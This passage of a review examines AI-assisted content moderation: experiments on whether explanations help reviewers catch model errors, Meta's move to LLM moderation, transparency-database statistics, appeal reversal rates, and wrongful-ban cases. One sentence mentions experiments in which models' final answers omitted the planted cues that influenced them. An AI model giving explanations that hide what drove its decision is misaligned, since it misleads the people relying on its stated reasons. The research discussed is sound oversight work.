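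The experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to interpret the moderation experiments, in which Snapchat's professionals resisted wrong tags but crowdworkers followed wrong arguments. Chen's participants saw both highlights and written reasons, and the written reasons misled them more. So the type of explanation probably matters as well as the reader's expertise. The tutors were also susceptible to written reasons. They relied on wrong advice less than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of the right advice and were less accurate overall (71.2% compared with 74.7%). However, each person saw only four wrong rulings in each setting, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of highlights.

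### A readable model whose mistakes people missed

Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with models that people can read assumes that they will notice when such a model makes a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results.

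Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model had two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could read its weights. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its prices, so they had learned something about how it worked. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than other people did. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the two bad prices.

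Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that these apartments had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A review screen could similarly show "this post contains a quotation" next to a flag. This would draw the reviewer's attention to a feature that often causes mistakes, without explaining how the classifier works.

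The result is a reason to test a readable model on reviewers before assuming that they will catch its errors. It does not rule out readable models, because an engineer with time to study the weights might find and fix the fault in how the model handles extra bathrooms.

### Explanations that helped people catch mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that separate the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In one, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing part of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.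 If a platform asked its reviewers whether explanations made them more confident in their decisions, they could therefore say yes even if the explanations hadn't made them more accurate.

A larger experiment with visual puzzles also found no significant benefit from explanations, but one with logic questions had a very different result. In the second, eighty people each answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six.

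| Help | Accepted right advice | Found the right answer when the advice was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people accepted right advice more often and also corrected wrong advice more often. If the explanations had only made people readier to agree, people would have corrected wrong advice less often. The explanations appear to have helped them tell right advice from wrong, which is what a platform with an accurate classifier needs its reviewers to do.

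Each group had only 20 people. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show that people with explanations did better than people alone. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong advice. That looks like a copying error, so it is unclear whether the gain in corrections is statistically significant. The gain in accuracy is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with more people. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

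### Checking the answer instead of the model

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone make a single decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This would explain why an explanation might help with a logic question but not with a beer review. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the model, though that may matter to an engineer looking for faults.

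Their main example comes from a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answers easier to check. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people must solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a path themselves.

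Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it was possible, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but advice without explanations had produced the same gain.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. They classed the expert arguments for LSAT questions as explanations that people cannot verify, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions were the ones that helped in 2026. Perhaps ChatGPT-5 set out steps that people could compare with the question, while the expert arguments were too short for that. But a hypothesis that can be made to fit any result in this way predicts little. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers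 would have to measure how long people need to check an answer with and without an explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will improve accuracy.

The hypothesis implies that explanations help moderators more when they point to evidence. For example, "The phrase *are parasites* compares immigrants to animals, which rule 4 bans" tells a reviewer which phrase and which rule to check. This saves almost no time on a three-word post, which the reviewer can check just by reading it. In a two-hour video, a timestamp could save nearly two hours, and a link to the right paragraph of a 26,000-word policy would also help.

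Pointing to a phrase lets a reviewer confirm that it is there, but not that the post breaks the rule. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise makes the label "positive" look right, and only someone who reads to the end will see that it is wrong. Highlighting "immigrants are parasites" in a post has the same weakness. A better explanation would also name the exceptions and where to look for them, for example "the post has no quotation marks, but it replies to another post". The reviewer could then open the other post.

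Another version of the maze has three exits, and the AI recommends the nearest. A path to that exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect people to need all three paths. Moderators face a similar problem when a post might break several rules, because evidence for one rule doesn't show that another fits worse. This may be why arguments for several legal provisions worked better than one recommendation when the AI was wrong.

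The account that posted only dog pictures is harder to check, because a reviewer who sees only the pictures cannot verify the software's claim about a shared phone, however clearly it is worded. A link to the login records would let the reviewer confirm the claim, though the records may not settle whether the account is fraudulent.

A reviewer also cannot verify from a single case that a system treats groups fairly. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from an AI when making decisions about applicants. Some used an AI that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

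### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think before they can accept advice.

The third apartment experiment used this order. People who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that those who estimated the price first noticed the odd layout before the weights could distract them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing separate experiments. The researchers did not randomly assign people to decide first or see the advice first.

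*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when they should. In 20 of them, participants worked through several steps, typically answering once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Researchers like this order because it shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But because nearly all the studies use it, they reveal little about whether answering first reduces overreliance. They may also overstate how independently moderators judge a post when they see the classifier's score as soon as they open it.

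Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Cohen and colleagues report that in the visual puzzles, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This is useful if confident people are usually right, but it also makes a reviewer who is sure of a mistaken reading more likely to keep it.

Showing the model's reasons need not add much time if the software does so only when the reviewer and the model disagree. If they disagree on 10% of posts and the reasons take 12 seconds to read (invented figures), the average added time is 1.2 seconds per post. The reviewer still has to judge every post independently, and the method cannot reveal mistakes that the reviewer and the model share. It does give the platform a record of the reviewer's first answer, which would show how often the model's reasons led reviewers to correct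 a wrong ruling or abandon a right one.

### What may not carry over to moderation

Participants took about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review, almost the same as Snapchat's moderators took per post. But participants worked at their own pace, and Bansal and colleagues paid them a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% and a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Since the AI was right only 84% of the time, nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. A moderator with a quota, however, has an incentive to agree with the AI, because agreeing is usually the fastest way through the queue.

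The participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, which taught them when to doubt the AI. A moderator may never learn that a removal was wrong unless the user appeals, and perhaps not even then.

The experiments were also short. Participants judged 50 reviews, 12 apartments or 10 logic questions, whereas a moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post could judge 1,600 in eight hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite evidence that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to notice its mistakes. Much of that evidence comes from other kinds of work, so the size of the effect on moderators is unknown, and a 13-minute experiment cannot measure it.

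Beer reviews and apartment prices are also not distressing. A moderator who has just watched a violent video may look less closely at the next one, and these experiments do not show whether an explanation would then do more good or more harm.

Finally, most of the tasks had undisputed answers. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews because they could not otherwise have scored people's answers. Fok and Weld draw on a distinction in psychology between problems whose solution one person can demonstrate to another and matters of judgement, where this is impossible. Demonstrating a solution requires people to share a system of rules, have enough information, be able to recognise a correct solution, and have the time and motivation to demonstrate it. "Immigrants are parasites" comes close to meeting these conditions, but a joke that half of a platform's experienced reviewers would remove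 does not, because the reviewers disagree about what the rule means. An explanation can show reviewers which words are at issue, but the policy team has to decide whether the rule covers those words.

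## Platform records of human review and reversal

Unlike the experiments, platform records cover years of rulings by professional moderators on real posts, including the models' real mistakes. But most of the figures platforms publish combine the output of classifiers, LLMs and people, so it is hard to tell how many errors the people catch. At Meta, people also handle a shrinking share of the work.

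### Meta gives reviewers' work to language models

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new systems as built on LLMs. Meta said people would still play a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. On its transparency site, Meta says people make the final decision on those appeals. It does not promise that a person will make the original decision to disable an account or decide appeals over single posts.

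One of Meta's examples shows why reviewers might struggle with account decisions. Somebody logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta says each change would look harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI identified the combination as a takeover. A reviewer could probably check that conclusion if the screen listed the three changes together.

In June, the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to a person. Of two summaries of the report, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the change in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it has already happened. Meta's own posts fit a later date better. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December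 2025) still described tests, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) said the company was beginning to deploy the systems. Both summaries give a target of about 90% or more for some types of content by the end of 2026.

In these cases the LLM reviews the post, and a person may never see it unless the user appeals. According to heise online, the LLMs were trained partly on reviewers' past rulings on appeals. As people rule on fewer cases, Meta will have fewer recent human rulings to train and test its models on.

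### What "13% fewer mistakes" compares

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations. Deciding whether a reviewer is still useful would require a different comparison, between the AI alone and the AI working with a reviewer.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the results. Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If those reviewers also supplied the correct answers for the tests, a "mistake" means only a disagreement with them.

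The 13% is also a relative figure, meaning that the AI made 87 mistakes for every 100 that reviewers made. Without the number of posts judged, nobody can calculate an error rate. In March, Meta had reported a drop of more than 60% in mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. The 13% average suggests much smaller gains on other content, although the tests may not be comparable.

An average can even hide a decline. Suppose reviewers make 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages, while the AI makes 60 and 27. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in the other languages.

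Something like this could reconcile Meta's figures with what its employees told *The Guardian* in November. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their accounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said the AI often removed harmless posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Some teams had lost at least a third of their staff, and one employee called them "skeleton teams". Users found it harder to get a mistake fixed, even if they knew someone at the company.

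The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error counts. People who deal with complaints also see more failures than successes, so their accounts cannot show that the AI is worse than the reviewers it replaced. The accounts are better evidence that the AI's mistakes have become harder to correct. Infobae also cites records from Repro Uncensored, an organisation that collects reports of online censorship. Users reported appealing in 296 cases, but only 98 of these had a documented response, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of the responses. Users chose which cases to report, so the proportion may not be typical.

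### Who made the decision, according to the EU database

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database and mark how far each decision was automated. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Two of the three most reported kinds of violation concerned unsafe products and consumer information, so shop listings probably account for a good part of the total.

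Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta describes extensive automation in its transparency reports. Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation but also reported making almost all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

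The 91% and 0% figures therefore do not establish that Facebook involves people more often than TikTok does. Some platforms also leave most of their decisions out of the database. In its transparency report, YouTube counted about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its rules, excluding advertisements, but the database held only 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions and submitted none to the database. Facebook's totals were much closer, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database.

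Even consistent labels would reveal little about how good the human review was. A decision labelled "partially automated" could involve a moderator who spent five minutes on the post and its context, or one who pressed "confirm" after two seconds. The Amsterdam court could not have learned from such a label what Uber's reviewers contributed.

### The error rates that platforms publish

Meta's main published measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed items. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break a tie. Meta's first worldwide figures, for the third quarter of 2025, put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

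By this measure, removals did not become less accurate while Meta was moving to LLMs, and on Instagram they may have become more accurate. But the figures do not separate rulings by LLMs, classifiers and people, or show whether accuracy fell in particular languages. They can also miss short failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period.

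How large these errors seem depends heavily on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that it had wrongly removed less than one in a thousand of all posts. Both can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. The first figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

Under the EU's reporting rules, platforms also publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all rulings that are right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. The table gives some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025.

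| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software can be almost 100% accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones. Its precision is 96% and its recall 52%. Its accuracy is 99.95%, because it made 502 mistakes in a million decisions.

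TikTok's 91.8% accuracy cannot be compared with Facebook's 100%, because TikTok seems to have calculated accuracy on a very different set of posts. Its three figures are consistent only if nearly all the posts it counted broke the rules. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of rulings, because a system with its reported precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate on any set. They may be averages across countries. YouTube's recall, taken literally, would mean that its software misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, but the figure probably reflects an unusual way of counting.

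Facebook's precision is also higher in the EU figure than in Meta's worldwide figures. The EU figure covers only automated systems, while the worldwide one includes reviewers' decisions. Those decisions may lower the worldwide average, but the two figures also cover different regions, and reviewers generally get the harder posts.

Even a low error rate affects many people. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, as TikTok's precision for the previous six months suggests, the software wrongly removed about 2.3 million items. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

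### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms and outside bodies also publish how often they reverse decisions, and these rates vary widely. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body to which EU users can take disputes with platforms, overturned 52% of the removals it could review. The figure for Facebook was 55%, although Meta estimates that only about 9% of Facebook's removals are wrong.

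These figures need not conflict, because users decide which removals to dispute. In the table below, a platform has removed 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. All the other numbers are invented.

| Who appeals | What the reviewers do | Successful appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 30 of the 90 users with wrongful removals, 27 of the other 910 | Decide every appeal correctly | 30 of 57 | 53% |
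| The same users | Reverse only 3 wrongful removals | 3 of 57 | 5% |
| 60 of the 90, 540 of the other 910 | Decide every appeal correctly | 60 of 600 | 10% |

The platform's original error rate is 9% in every row. Where the reversal rate is 5%, the reviewers have confirmed 27 wrongful removals, so a low reversal rate is not necessarily evidence of accurate moderation. In the last row, perhaps because appealing takes one tap, the platform corrects twice as many mistakes as in the first row and has a much lower reversal rate.

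However, human review can be more effective when users choose which removals to appeal. The reviewers in the earlier invented example reverse 60% of wrong removals and 5% of right ones. If they reviewed all 1,000 posts, errors would fall from 90 to about 82. If they reviewed only the 57 appeals in the first row, errors would fall to about 73, because more than half of those removals were wrong.

A reviewer needs enough evidence to decide an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows how often that evidence is missing. The centre made about 10,300 decisions, including disputes over posts that platforms had left up. It could examine the content in only 2,907 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 72% of its decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.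 Counting those defaults as reversals would raise the rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had reviewed the platform's decision in those cases.

Account suspensions were the worst case. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but obtained enough content to decide fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about a third of those. The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but some replied that they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile description. For the account with the dog pictures, even the last post would not help, because the software relied on logins and shared devices. The centre's decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried them out.

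### Inferring human review from delay on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as a stream of data, so outsiders can study them without relying on the company's totals. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (September 2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues analysed 10.6 million labels that Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. They measured how long Bluesky took to label each post after a user created it. They assumed that labels applied within seconds and in large numbers came from software, and that delays of hours or days indicated substantial human involvement.

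| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 33.9 seconds |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3 to 9.7 hours |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 4.0 to 47.0 days |

Bluesky's own transparency report confirms this split between software and people. Bluesky also reported that people apply 18% of nudity labels, which fits the long delays for a minority of those posts. People applied none of the labels for sexual art in 2025, according to the report, yet the median delay for those labels was 10.8 days. Singh and colleagues found a likely explanation in the previous year's report, where Bluesky wrote that it mostly used this label after users appealed because software had misclassified their art.

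A very short delay is good evidence of automation, because nobody reviews millions of images within seconds of posting, but a long delay is much weaker evidence of human judgement. A post may wait 13 days because nobody reports it until then, or because the queue is long, and the moderator may still spend only ten seconds on it. Software can also label old posts, for example after engineers change a rule. Half of the takedown delays fall between 7.3 and 9.7 hours, a surprisingly narrow range that could mean software removes posts in batches. We also can't tell from the delay whether a moderator judged a post independently or accepted a model's suggestion.

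Singh and colleagues also judged whether 1,000 labelled posts were harmful under Bluesky's policy. They agreed with 90.3% of the labels from the mostly automated categories and 75.5% of those from the categories that involve more human review. For "rude", they agreed with only 50.9%. This does not show that Bluesky's moderators are less accurate than its software, partly because rudeness is harder to define than pornography. Almost all the posts labelled rude were also replies, and the researchers saw them without the rest of the conversation, which the moderators may have seen.

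In a random sample of 1,000 other posts, the researchers judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be from about 10% to 40%. All six labels came from the mostly automated categories. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that belonged in the categories with more human review, probably because moderators mainly see posts that somebody has reported.

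Singh and colleagues could trace some of the software's mistakes without understanding the network behind it. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier, which returns scores for about a hundred visual concepts, and published rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. The researchers found 36 harmful images that both Bluesky and their own run of these rules had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score fell short of its threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave a high score to a concept that no rule used. Engineers can address both kinds of fault by changing the rules. Bluesky may have changed its rules since publishing them in 2024, but the published version reproduced 92.6% of the labels on a test set.

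### The Oversight Board's call for evidence

After Meta announced its new systems, the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged the company to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They also called for independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions.

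On 1 October 2026, the Board asked for public comments to help it write guidance for all companies that moderate with LLMs. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the benefits it hopes for:

- fewer wrongful removals
- better explanations for users
- enforcement on a scale that classifiers and human reviewers cannot reach
- less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material
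- better moderation in languages for which little training data exists

The Board also names risks, including bias, invented output, difficulty with sarcasm and coded language, and failures during crises. Some of the hoped-for benefits are still in doubt. Meta's employees report the most trouble in languages other than English, where the Board hopes for improvement. An LLM can give users a more specific explanation than a classifier can, but in the experiments with planted cues, models' final answers often left out what had influenced them. Users could therefore receive clearer reasons that are no more accurate about how the decision was made.

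Among other things, the Board wants evidence on how LLMs compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit it. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to examine comparisons that the public cannot. The most informative comparison would have the LLM alone, reviewers alone, and reviewers who can see the LLM's ruling each judge the same posts, and would report errors separately for each language.

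## Case reports of wrongful removals and bans

Unlike published error rates, individual cases sometimes show what a reviewer had on the screen when a mistake went uncorrected, especially when the Oversight Board has questioned Meta about the case. They also make it possible to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the reviewer had known exactly why the model acted and nothing else had changed.

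### Bans for child exploitation that Meta reversed

In 2025 and 2026, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly accused them of child sexual exploitation and disabled their accounts. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster about mistaken bans, often over this accusation. Meta denied a wider problem with accounts but frequently reversed bans after the BBC asked about them.

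Meta banned the account of a 16-year-old in Maryland who trains dogs and performs with them. CBS News' *Meta finds Baltimore County teen did not violate sexual exploitation policy* reports that Meta rejected her appeal within 24 hours, then restored the account within hours of a reporter's inquiry. Meta said by email that it had reviewed the account and found that its activity followed the rules. PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) describes a similar reversal for a 19-year-old in Kansas who films athletes. Meta admitted the error but did not answer questions about its cause.

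Meta did not publicly identify what its software had acted on in any of these cases. Users learned which rule they had supposedly broken, but not which post had broken it. One woman told WMAR-2 News (*Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*) that Meta had refused to give her the reason, citing privacy and security. A 21-year-old in Texas suspected a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thought they looked younger. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

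Sometimes a user's posts cannot have caused the ban. WSB-TV's *Mom of 3's small business Instagram account wrongly flagged* mentions a woman who lost her account although she had never posted on it. The software might have reacted to her profile picture, her messages, a linked account or somebody else's use of hers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers seized the accounts of a community group, JuneteenthNY, and that Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers had uploaded such material, the classifier may have been right about it. A feature attribution would then have highlighted the right part of the image, but a reviewer would have needed the login history to see that the group was not responsible.

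It is usually unclear whether a person took part in the decision. CBS News asked Meta whether people are involved in the original decision or the appeal, and got no answer. The best evidence of human review concerns a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan. Meta banned him in May 2025, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the breach. Meta restored the account in late July with an apology. Meta banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case.

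The BBC doesn't report what that moderator saw. If it was a harmless photo, the moderator could have cleared Ryan without knowing anything about the model. If it was only a label such as "child exploitation", the moderator would have needed the underlying evidence. A faithful explanation would have been most useful if the model had flagged Ryan for a pattern across hundreds of messages, because the moderator could have used it to find the ones to read. The second ban suggests that Meta reversed the first without fixing its cause, although a different system may have been responsible.

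Meta reversed some of these bans so quickly that its staff or software could probably have reassessed the accounts with information Meta already had. Many users apparently could not get anyone with the evidence and the authority to look. This is uncertain, because a company might also restore an account to avoid bad publicity. Press attention did not always get an account restored. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* reports that a high-school student who mostly posted her artwork was still locked out, and that Meta had told her she could not request another review.

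### A justified ban that came too late

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first decision on a permanently disabled account. Meta had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers and asked the Board to examine the ban and five of the account's posts. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates the posts to between December 2024 and July 2025. Two of them showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because of these threats and agreed that the other three posts broke Meta's rules.

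But Meta had reviewed neither threat until the journalist complained to employees she knew. They escalated her complaint twice. The first time, Meta removed only a post that used a sexual insult against her. The second time, it identified the threats and disabled the account. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

The decision doesn't mention a model flagging the threats, so there may have been no score to explain. When users report an account, Meta's reviewers look at its profile picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, so they could easily miss an older threat. Anyone who saw a bullseye over a journalist's face could recognise a threat without a classifier. The Board also thought Meta's criteria for immediate bans, such as "user behavior and recent activity", were too vague, and that this may have contributed to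 the failure.

More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments on the case, most about their own bans. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of child exploitation, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. In the Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one man writes that Meta suspended and reinstated the same account several times before disabling it permanently. These reports are self-selected, since people who lost an account had a strong reason to write, whether or not they had broken the rules, while those whose appeals went well had little. The Board has no authority to hear these complaints as appeals, and it calls the reports of instant rejections anecdotal.

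Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It instead set out principles for all social media companies, including these:

- Publish the rules for disabling accounts, and separate gradual penalties from bans for a single violation.
- Tell users which rule they broke, how to appeal, and what part automation played in the review and the penalty.
- Keep the reasons and the appeal process available to users who have lost their accounts.
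- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in edge cases.
- Report how many accounts the platform disabled under each type of rule, broken down by region and language.

None of these principles requires a company to explain how a model calculated a score. A user who knows that software made the decision, and which rule it applied, can ask for human review and argue about the rule.

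Human review of edge cases depends on someone or something identifying them. A system that sends only uncertain cases to people will not send a harmless family photo that a classifier has scored at 0.99. The Board partly avoids this problem by emphasizing violations that lead to an immediate ban, since a platform can identify those from the penalty, however confident the model was.

Some difficult account decisions involve no model. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a case in which two users reported an Instagram account and a human reviewer judged its profile picture. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and the account's name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. The reviewer could see the picture, so the Board's question is how much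 a picture and a name reveal about an account's purpose, which an explanation of a classifier could not answer.

### The cartoon that software kept removing

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers appear to beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a human reviewer who had mistakenly added the image to a "bank" for content about criminal organisations. Software searches the platform for images in the bank, and it found and removed copies of the cartoon.

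"This image matches one in the bank" would have been a short, complete and faithful explanation of the software's decision, but it would not have told anyone whether the cartoon broke a rule. It might even have misled a reviewer. Meta told the Board that its banks can also guide people reviewing banked content, so a reviewer could take an earlier colleague's mistake as evidence.

To guard against such mistakes, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. If each reviewer independently misjudged 5% of images (an invented figure), both would misjudge only one in 400. But their mistakes may not be independent, since a violent picture that resembles an official emblem could mislead both for the same reason. The Board does not explain in its decision how this image entered the bank despite the requirement.

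Most reviewers who saw the cartoon on appeal judged it correctly, and 210 of the 215 users who appealed succeeded. Meta rejected the appeal from the user whose case later reached the Board, but changed its reason for the removal from the rule on dangerous organisations to the one on inciting violence. Whoever handled that appeal therefore made the wrong decision without simply repeating the match.

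The cartoon stayed in the bank after 210 successful appeals, so the software could keep removing copies. The high number of reversals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company had still not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible for judging the image. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board took the case.

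The appeal reviewers could correct decisions about single posts, but they either could not correct the bank or were not expected to. An explanation that named the bank entry would have helped if they could also have removed or suspended it. The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images with many successful appeals, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists this as being implemented in part.

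### Medical photographs and a confirmed flag

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a case where human review confirmed the software's decision. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The father's phone automatically copied his photographs to Google's servers, where a model built to find previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred.

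The father had explained the infection in his first appeal, which Google rejected within days. His later appeal, which included the police report, also failed. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* quotes a follow-up article in which the newspaper confirmed that human moderators had judged the images to be violations after the algorithm flagged them.

Google's reviewers could see the photographs but had not detected a rash or redness, according to Claire Lilley, the company's head of child safety operations. She said a wider search of the account had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google considered problematic. The father did not remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. According to the digital rights organisation EFF, Google employees looked through his entire collection of photos. They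 therefore had far more material than most moderators get.

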